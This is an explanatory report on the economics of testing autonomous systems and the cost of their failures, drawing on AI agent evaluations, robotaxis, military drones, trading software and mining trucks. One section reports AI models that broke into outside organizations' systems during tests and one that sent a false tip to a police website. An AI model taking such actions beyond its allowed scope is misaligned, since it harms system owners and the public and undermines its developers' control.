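Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026) report in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, covering nine models on nine sets of tasks. The average was $1.84 a run. Repeating everything eight times to see whether the agents are consistent would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, a test in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent for a single pass.

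Testing each task repeatedly can greatly change the measured success rate. On one customer-service test, the rate fell from 60 percent for a single attempt to 25 percent when all eight attempts had to succeed. If every task had the same 60 percent chance each time, fewer than 2 percent of tasks would have succeeded all eight times. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and a buyer who can identify those tasks can give them to people.

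Researchers have made single-answer tests 100 to 200 times cheaper by using fewer questions, with little effect on how the models rank. For tests of agents, Ghosh and colleagues found that costs fell by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Ranking models is also much easier than showing that one of them rarely fails. A short test may identify the better of two agents without revealing whether that agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 tasks.

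The table applies the rule of three to the two average costs, taking PaperBench's as $475 a paper.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 a run | Cost at $475 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $140,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $1.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $550,000 | $140 million |

These costs apply only if the agent never fails and software can grade every run. They also leave out the work of writing thousands of realistic tasks, which could easily cost more than the computing. A company that rents its model would also have to repeat much of the test each time the provider retired the model it was using.

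*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concludes that most organizations can't afford reliable test coverage for agents. It cites the article by Ghosh and colleagues for this claim, so it isn't separate evidence. The claim is plausible for long tasks with very low permitted failure rates, but too strong for short tasks that a computer can grade.

### Cheaper evidence

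Simulation can reduce the cost of testing. Testers can simulate thousands of variations of a dangerous situation overnight, even if a car meets it only once in a million miles. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests. However, testers must first think of the situation and model it accurately. Steckler recalls that US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by disguising themselves as trees or hiding inside cardboard boxes. Testers also need real driving data to know how often each situation occurs.

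Another option is to count more common events. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued for counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so the share of crashes that kill someone should stay similar. Counting crashes cuts the minimum mileage in the table of driving tests from 275 million to 1.6 million.

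The argument is stronger for passengers than for people outside the car, who have no seat belts or airbags. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Brookings recounts that the car's software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. An autonomous car may avoid most of the minor crashes that human drivers have and still make rare, deadly mistakes of its own. If it had half as many crashes, but each was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by 50 percent.

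Another problem with crash counts is that people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 382 including unreported ones. A company that reports every minor crash would look worse than it should compared with the lower rate. Injury crashes are a reasonable compromise, since people report a larger share of them and they are still about 70 times as common as deaths.

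Companies can also collect evidence while earning money from their systems. Running a large taxi service now produces, as a by-product, road evidence that looked unaffordable in 2016. The insurers' research group IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless taxis drove 20.9 million miles in Phoenix in 2024, up from 74,000 in 2020. The 2024 total is about what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive in a year, and passengers paid for the rides.

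Road testing puts the public at risk while this evidence accumulates. Over 275 million miles, cars as safe as human drivers would be involved in about three deaths on average, and cars twice as dangerous in about six. The results apply best to the roads, weather and software versions in the tests. Armed forces can't gather much evidence this way, because they have smaller fleets and may not meet the conditions that matter until a war begins.

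### Machine-checked proofs

In formal verification, an engineer writes down exactly what a program must do or must never do, then proves mathematically that the code complies for every permitted input, so no sampling is needed. A computer checks each step of the proof.

Formal verification used to take too much labor for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification in 2009 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

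In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults by running programs on unusual inputs. Such testing can only sample the possible inputs, while the proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes.

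At the rate of the seL4 project, 180 million lines of proof would have taken people 18,000 years of work. This estimate exaggerates the saving, because people would have written shorter proofs. The seL4 team also proved that its system does what the specification requires, which is harder than proving only that a program won't crash or misuse memory, as most of the new proofs do. Still, the work found hundreds of faults that earlier testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

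EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply only to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. They don't cover larger inputs, other ways of using the same code or a fault in the physical chip. A program can also meet its specification and still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

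Proofs could make updates cheaper to check. A changed program needs a new proof, just as it would otherwise need new test miles, but if AI can write the proof, the owner doesn't have to wait for millions of miles of driving.

Proofs could cover the code that passes messages between an autonomous vehicle's sensors and its brakes. They can't yet show that the vehicle will recognize a pedestrian, because nobody has exactly defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The Uber car hit someone while its software was still running.

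## What do failures cost, and who pays for them?

Testing gives an estimate of how often a machine fails. To find the expected cost of failures, the owner multiplies that frequency by the average loss per failure. If a driverless truck has one serious accident per million hours of work, and the accident costs $10 million, the expected cost is $10 an hour.

Pilots and early budgets usually miss losses like this. The 20 hypothetical trucks in the earlier example work a combined 40,000 hours a year, so a one-year pilot would have a 96 percent chance of ending without a serious accident. Over ten years, the chance would still be 67 percent. An owner who budgets from experience would therefore set aside nothing for serious accidents until one happened. The example includes $2 an hour for extra failures. If the true figure were $10, the net saving of $5 an hour would become a loss of $3.

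Only losses beyond what people would have caused count against the machine, as in the net saving formula. Suppose human drivers have the same accident once every 500,000 hours. Their accidents cost $20 an hour, so the trucks save $10 an hour on accidents, and the net saving rises to $17. We can't tell which case applies without the human accident rate, even if we have a complete list of the machine's crashes.

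### Reapers lost over Yemen and Iran

The United States lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones, about a quarter of its Reaper fleet, in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) takes this count from the Washington Post and adds that more than 20 others went down in 2024 and 2025, during campaigns against the Houthis in Yemen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* attributes at least seven losses in 2025 to the Houthis, who were attacking ships in the Red Sea.

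A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, and the Post put the loss over Iran at $1.3 billion, Pandey reports in *US Lost 45 MQ-9 Reaper Drones In War*. That total uses the bottom of the price range. At $50 million each, replacing the 45 drones would cost $2.25 billion. Replacing the seven lost in 2025 would cost $210 million to $350 million.

The Air Force may not need to replace all 45 lost Reapers. It was already retiring its oldest ones and planned to keep 140 through 2035. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists 182, which is probably the prewar number, since 45 is a quarter of it. Losing 45 would leave 137, three short of the plan. The real loss is larger than three aircraft if Iran shot down newer Reapers than the ones due to retire, but it could still be well below $1.3 billion.

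Whether these losses count as failures is debatable. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft reportedly lost or damaged, 49 of them uncrewed. According to CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, the United States is much more willing to risk uncrewed aircraft than crewed ones. Some of the higher loss rate that CBO found for drones therefore reflects commanders' choices rather than unreliable machines. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, told Congress in May that the Reaper was "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*.

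Losing a crewed aircraft can lead to further losses during the effort to rescue its crew, which an uncrewed aircraft such as the Reaper doesn't require. After an F-15E fighter went down over Iran, US forces deliberately destroyed two special operations transports supporting the search for its crew, and a rescue helicopter was damaged.

The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, if a crewed aircraft costs $100 million and carries two people, losing it with its crew would cost about $126 million, roughly as much as four Reapers at $30 million each. So the drones reduced the cost of failure if commanders would otherwise have sent such aircraft and Iran would have shot down at least one for every four Reapers it hit.

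If commanders would otherwise have sent nothing, the information and strikes from each flight must be worth the whole expected loss. That is harder against an enemy with air defenses, because the Air Force intended the Reaper mainly for places without serious opposition. Iran shot Reapers down with relatively cheap weapons, according to TechRadar's *$1.3 billion lost as 45 US MQ-9 Reaper drones were decimated*. Two more Reaper losses count as failures by any definition because the aircraft crashed outside combat.

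### The crash that ended Cruise's service

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars and later laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016.

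The direct costs of the crash were tiny by comparison. Press reports put the settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million, and Cruise paid about $2 million in penalties to federal and state authorities, mainly over incomplete or false reports. An expected-cost estimate that included only compensation and fines would have left out nearly all of General Motors' losses.

However, General Motors had spent most of the $10 billion before the crash in October 2023, so the total isn't the cost of the crash. Cruise was already losing well over $1 billion a year, and General Motors attributed the closure to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. Cruise might have failed even without the crash, or it might eventually have paid off.

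It is also hard to compare Cruise's cars with human drivers. A human driver started the accident, and people rather than software decided what to tell the regulators. A human in the Cruise car's place might also have hit the woman, but probably wouldn't have driven on with her under the car. Nobody outside the company can calculate whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers overall, because Cruise didn't publish the necessary mileage.

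### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new trading code on seven of eight servers but not the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an obsolete program, which was still on the eighth server. That program kept sending orders because its check for whether it had bought or sold enough no longer worked.

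While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the server made about four million trades. Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which let the old program run there too. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

The size of a loss like this depends on how fast the system acts and how long people take to stop it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, stopping the trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million, which the firm could have survived, having earned about $115 million the year before. A human trader who misread an instruction couldn't make millions of trades before a colleague noticed.

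Knight needed $400 million within days from outside investors, who received most of the company in return. Getco, a competitor, took Knight over the next year. The trading software followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI, but an AI agent with permission to make payments could cause a loss in the same way.

### Waymo's freeway pauses and recalls

Waymo's freeway service shows that an operator can lose money even if its cars hurt nobody. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and has since paused the service twice.

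Waymo first paused its freeway robotaxi routes in May 2026 while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June, it began recalling 3,871 vehicles (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2026). The cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognize the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

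The problem came back in November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and a separate incident involved highway patrol cars, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Despite that headline, the DMV's November 11 order covered only California, and Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. The DMV called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety," according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo must show that it has fixed the problem before the state lifts the restriction.

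*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas and kept its service on city streets running during the pause. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and the company says no collisions or injuries resulted from the freeway incidents.

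There is no public estimate of what the pause costs. If a tenth of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides had used a freeway, losing all of them at $20 each would reduce revenue by $1 million a week. The average loss per affected ride is probably less than $20, since some passengers will accept a slower route.

The freeway recall was the sixth for Waymo's driverless cars. Earlier ones covered flooded roads, stopped school buses and low-speed collisions with gates and utility poles. By November 30 Waymo had issued two more on a single day, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). These recalls are less expensive than the term suggests, because Waymo owns the cars and doesn't have to persuade thousands of customers to visit a garage.

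Shared software makes these interruptions larger. A taxi company that catches one driver ignoring roadwork barriers can suspend that driver and keep the others working. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault on one freeway is a reason to take them all off freeways. A working fix also reaches every car, although the corrective steps after May evidently weren't enough.

### Waymo's crash record

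These failures have to be weighed against the crashes Waymo's cars avoided. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
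| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. Any injury to anyone in the crash counts, regardless of fault.

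About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without that adjustment, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use this correction and still show large reductions.

The human benchmark also explains most of the variation between cities in Waymo's crash reduction. Waymo's injury crash rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in every city, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The 90 percent reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on whether the human rate there is accurate.

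An outside study supports the overall conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

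The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two limits of the IIHS study. The study does not cover freeway driving, which accounts for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and driverless cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, made the second point about Waymo's own figures, finding that 45 percent of the company's reported crashes involved a car without passengers (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*).

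Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to measure the effect of empty cars, using data from several driverless car companies. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66 percent of the human ones. When Jang left out the empty driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. That gap is in the share of crashes that hurt someone, so the 42 percent can't be applied to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile.

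Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag figures show the same 82 percent reduction. That is a good answer on crash severity, but empty miles deliver no rides. If 45 percent of Waymo's miles were empty, the same share as its crashes, it would have about 1.2 injury crashes for every million miles it carried a passenger. That rate would still be a large improvement, about two thirds below the human benchmark.

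The record also excludes harm that doesn't involve a collision. In March 2026, for example, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven enough miles to make one statistically reliable.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, so the failure term in the net saving formula is negative for this service. Waymo's figures imply 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles. If the average injury crash costs $100,000 (an invented figure), the benefit is 31 cents a mile. Much of that benefit goes to other road users and their insurers, so it won't all appear in Waymo's accounts.

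### AI agents on other people's systems

In 2026, several AI developers had to deal with agents that mistakenly acted on real systems. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside organizations' systems during security tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The tests were meant to be simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report.

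There seems to be no public figure for the total cost, but some of its parts are clear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. Developers have to delay tests that need the internet or build realistic copies of websites. Staff also had to search old records for similar cases and notify the people affected.

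The legal costs could be larger. The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects it may face significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The investigation also covers privacy and other consumer protection questions, so the safety incidents may account for only part of these costs.

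Outsiders bore some of the burden. One Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to find and report it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

Anthropic described the impact of the website incidents as minimal. Even if that is right, the response could cost far more than the damage, as it did for Cruise. The expected cost per task can't be calculated from these reports because they omit the number of comparable tasks that agents completed without trouble. Human security testers sometimes attack the wrong system too, but nobody seems to have published how often.

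### Operators, insurers and everyone else

| Loss | Who paid most of it | Who else was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reapers over Yemen and Iran | US taxpayers | Commanders who had fewer drones left |
| Cruise's crash and closure | General Motors and other investors | The injured woman and laid-off staff |
| Knight Capital's trades | Knight's shareholders | Other traders, many of whom gained |
| Waymo's freeway pause | Waymo | Passengers with slower trips |
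| AI agents' unintended actions | AI developers | Owners of the affected systems |

Most of Knight's $460 million loss was a transfer to the sellers who made money when its software bought shares at bad prices, so the economy as a whole lost much less. The Cruise crash, by contrast, caused an injury that compensation can't undo.

Insurance turns a rare large loss into a regular premium, which makes it visible in a budget before anything goes wrong. The premium is hard to set when a machine has a short record. Insurers commonly use a credibility formula:

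expected claims = Z × the operator's own record + (1 − Z) × a comparison group's record

Z ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the operator's record becomes more informative. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this kind of pricing to driverless cars that move into new conditions, using Waymo's mileage as an example. It cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

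Suppose claims cost 10 cents a mile for human drivers and 1 cent for Waymo. If an insurer gave Waymo's own record a weight (Z) of 0.9 and the human record the remaining 0.1, it would expect claims of 1.9 cents a mile. If Waymo then entered a city with snow and the insurer lowered Z to 0.2, expected claims would rise to 8.2 cents, even if the cars drove just as well there. Operators who expand quickly may therefore pay higher premiums because insurers are uncertain about their risk, in addition to paying for crashes.

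An insurer can pool losses cheaply if they happen independently. But a faulty update could cause claims from thousands of vehicles in one week, and the insurer would need much more capital to cover them. Liability insurance pays people the operator has harmed, so it wouldn't normally have compensated General Motors for the loss of permission to operate or for the money already spent on Cruise.

When an operator has too little money or insurance to cover the damages, the injured person may bear the remaining cost. California requires companies with driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. The reported settlement for the Cruise crash exceeded that amount, and the injured woman could collect it because General Motors owned the company. A start-up with little beyond the legal minimum might not have been able to pay.

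Customers may bear more of the loss from an AI agent's mistake than they expect. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability, often to about what the customer has paid in fees, so a customer could recover only a few thousand dollars after a million-dollar mistake. The customer's own insurance may not cover the rest. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business whose policy includes them could be insured against an employee's mistake but not against the same mistake by the agent that replaced the employee.

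## Where have driverless vehicles and machines saved money?

Driverless haul trucks in Australian iron ore mines have cut costs, according to the companies that run them. Automated container ports have cut labor but saved less money than their owners expected. Waymo's robotaxis may now cost less per ride than a taxi with a driver, but only before counting what Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, spend on development and expansion.

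Few of these results come from audited accounts. Most come from the owners, who want investors to think well of the machines, or from outside analysts, who have to guess the numbers owners keep secret.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how much they rely on remote staff. Waymo replied in a letter that it has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). About half of its agents work in the Philippines. At the time, Waymo had more than 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles and gave 400,000 rides a week.

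Waymo had 70 agents on duty for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the 70 include the specialist team that deals with crashes and emergency services. Filling 70 seats around the clock takes about 300 people working 40-hour weeks, or one for every ten cars.

The agents can handle so many cars because they don't watch or drive them. When a car's software has low confidence in a decision, such as how to get around an obstacle, it sends a question to whichever agent is free. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and can reject the answer.

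All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. California's regulator publishes some data on this. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in the state made 161,824 stops where the remote team helped, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

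Cruise's cars needed far more help than Waymo's. In 2023 the company confirmed that its staff assisted each car every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. It had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The real difference in how often the cars needed help is probably smaller, because Waymo's count covers only stops. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve most of their requests for help before an agent answers.

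Waymo also said better software had reduced requests per mile over time. The rate of stops in California didn't fall between the second and third quarters of 2026, though two quarters are too few to show a trend.

The 70 agents would cost about 9 cents a mile, assuming an average wage of $30 an hour across American and Philippine staff. Even at twice that wage, remote assistance would be a small part of the cost of a ride. But the agents need training and supervision. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

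Most of the labor may be in jobs other than remote assistance. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards, depot managers and professional drivers who test the technology, and says that remote agents are few by comparison. Waymo didn't say how many of these other workers it has, and it refused to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car. If Waymo needed as many per car and each cost $60,000 a year, they would add about $1.50 to the cost of every mile.

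### The cost of a robotaxi ride

In 2017 General Motors told investors that its driverless taxis would cost less than $1 a mile by 2025, compared with about $2.50 for ride-hailing with a human driver. It stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis before then, so the best test of the forecast is Waymo.

Waymo doesn't publish its cost per mile, and it keeps secret almost everything needed to calculate one: what it pays for a finished car, how long the car lasts, and what it spends on depots, cleaning, mapping and insurance. The table below is therefore a rough estimate.

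Waymo uses two kinds of car. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) puts the price of a fully equipped Jaguar, the older model, at $150,000 to $200,000. The newer Ojai starts from a Chinese-built vehicle that costs about $32,000 before import duties and the sensors and computers that make it driverless. FutureSearch reports duties of about 127 percent, which would raise the price to about $73,000 before Waymo added any equipment. FutureSearch also calculates that a car could pay for itself in three or four months, but this uses the $32,000 price, which leaves out both the duties and the equipment. The table assumes $100,000, the figure implied by the yearly depreciation in an estimate by the website Live in the Future.

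Each car gives about 20 rides a day, according to FutureSearch. In California each ride now requires about 8.2 miles of driving, including miles without passengers, so a car would cover about 60,000 miles a year. The table uses an assumed life of four years per car.

| Cost per mile driven | Jaguar | Ojai | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $0.73 | $0.42 | $175,000 or $100,000, over 240,000 miles |
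| Depots, chargers and cleaning | $0.33 | $0.33 | Assumed $20,000 per car per year |
| Insurance | $0.13 | $0.13 | $8,000 a year (Live in the Future) |
| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.10 | Assumed |
| Remote assistance | $0.09 | $0.09 | 70 agents at an assumed $30 an hour |
| Maintenance | $0.08 | $0.08 | $5,000 a year (Live in the Future) |
| Mapping and roadside recovery | $0.05 | $0.05 | Assumed $3,000 per car per year |
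| Total | $1.51 | $1.20 | |

FutureSearch quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $1.40 a mile, which is similar to FutureSearch's own total. Because the two are similar, the total is more reliable than its parts, but both estimates depend on outsiders' guesses.

A ride therefore costs about $12 in a Jaguar and $10 in an Ojai. A ride with a human driver would cost about $16.60 if the driver costs $25 an hour, completes two rides in that time, drives the same distance per ride and uses an ordinary car that costs 50 cents a mile. By this estimate, the robotaxi saves $4 to $7 a ride, even though it costs more than twice as much per mile to own and run as the ordinary car.

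Passengers haven't received that saving. In late 2025, a Bay Area study by the price-comparison company Obi found average fares of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to ThePricer. People may be paying extra for a newer car, privacy or the novelty.

How much Waymo makes on a ride depends on whether the cost of the car is counted. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* estimates that operators like Waymo keep roughly 60 percent of the fare after the direct costs of the ride, but it mentions the cost of financing the cars separately. Based on the figures in the table, Waymo would keep 68 percent of a $19.69 fare before paying for the Jaguar and 37 percent after.

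### Empty miles and development spending

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider, earning no fare, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. The average ride was 4.25 miles long, so Waymo drove almost four empty miles for each ride. Reducing the empty share to 41.1 percent again would save about $1.40 a ride in a Jaguar.

Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that cars were being used to prepare for new areas, or that Waymo distributed them less efficiently while its freeway service recovered from a pause. Charging is another cause. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a paper on managing robotaxi fleets, points out that a Jaguar has a range of about 250 miles and may have to return to a central depot several times a day, sometimes when demand is highest. Human drivers also drive empty miles, but much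 of that time is unpaid and they buy much of the fuel themselves.

The largest cost is missing from the table. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's results separately. If all of the loss were Waymo's, it would be more than $300 per ride.

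If Waymo accounts for half the loss, or about $1 billion a quarter, it would need roughly another 10 million rides a week in Jaguars, or 8 million in Ojais, to cover it at the fares and costs above. Waymo now gives about half a million rides a week, but Uber's platform handles about 300 million according to Sacra, so growth on that scale may be possible. This estimate assumes that Waymo can grow without spending more on development, opening cities or cutting its fares.

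Waymo probably saves on operating costs per ride, but it is still far from recovering what it spent to reach that point. General Motors' forecast of less than $1 a mile was too optimistic for Waymo's present cars, though a cheaper vehicle that drove fewer empty miles could come close to it.

### Driverless trucks in iron ore mines

A haul truck in a large open-pit mine carries more than 200 tons of rock along the same few private roads, day and night. The mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in 2008 in the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia.

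Rio Tinto estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional truck in 2017, with loading and hauling costs about 15 percent lower per unit of work. Driverless trucks work longer because they don't stop for meals or shift changes. If a conventional truck worked 6,000 hours a year, another 700 would be a 12 percent increase. A mine that used to need 100 trucks could then manage with about 90, saving the owner money on trucks as well as wages.

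These are Rio Tinto's own figures, and it doesn't seem to have published an earlier forecast to check them against. Komatsu, which supplies some of the trucks, also advertises a cost reduction of about 15 percent, but that is weak confirmation because Rio Tinto is one of its main customers. Fortescue, another Australian iron ore company, has reported a 30 percent rise in productivity. Its result and Rio Tinto's could both be right, since productivity and cost are different measures.

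Neither company has published enough to separate the effect of the driverless system from other changes. Driverless trucks need well-kept roads, accurate maps and careful scheduling, which would also help trucks with drivers. A mining company might also choose its easiest site to automate first. A fair test would compare similar pits in the same years and give the human drivers the same roads and schedules.

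The 15 percent saving applies only to loading and hauling. If those cost $4 per ton of ore (an invented figure), the saving is 60 cents a ton. That is small compared with the price of iron ore, but a mine that moves 100 million tons a year would save $60 million annually.

Some of the work moved to Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away, where Rio Tinto has a control center for its mines, railway and ports. Controllers there watch the trucks and assign them work, while people at the mine maintain the sensors, radio network and digital map. There seems to be no public count of all these jobs before and after automation. Even if part of a saving came from moving staff to Perth, it would still be real, because a company has to fly in, house and feed the people who work at a remote mine.

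The wage saving is unusually large because a truck that runs around the clock needs four or five drivers. At an assumed full cost of $150,000 each, five drivers cost $750,000 a year. Driverless equipment that cost $1.5 million and lasted ten years would cost $150,000 a year, leaving $600,000 a year of the wage saving for controllers, maintenance and software.

Driverless trucks still have accidents. In 2014, at BHP's Jimblebar mine in the Pilbara, one turned right at an intersection and collided with an oncoming water truck, whose driver had tried to avoid it. Mines can reduce this risk by tracking every vehicle and restricting where people drive, but cities can't impose the same controls on their residents.

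### Rio Tinto's driverless railway

Rio Tinto had more trouble automating its trains than its trucks. AutoHaul, which drives the company's iron ore trains from the mines to the coast with no one on board, was supposed to be an obvious next step, since the trains run on Rio Tinto's own tracks through country where few people live.

| | Plan in 2012 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $518 million | $940 million |
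| First driverless trains | 2014 | First delivery of ore in July 2018 |
| Full system in use | 2015 | End of 2018 |

AutoHaul's final cost was 81 percent above budget, and the system was about three years late. In 2016 Rio Tinto lowered its forecast for 2017 ore shipments, citing the delay as a reason. The ore was still in the ground, so the company mostly postponed those sales.

An 81 percent overrun is high even for a railway, but not extraordinary. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found that rail projects, nearly all for trains with drivers, overran by an average of 45 percent, and many by much more. Some of AutoHaul's overrun would probably have happened on any railway project of its size.

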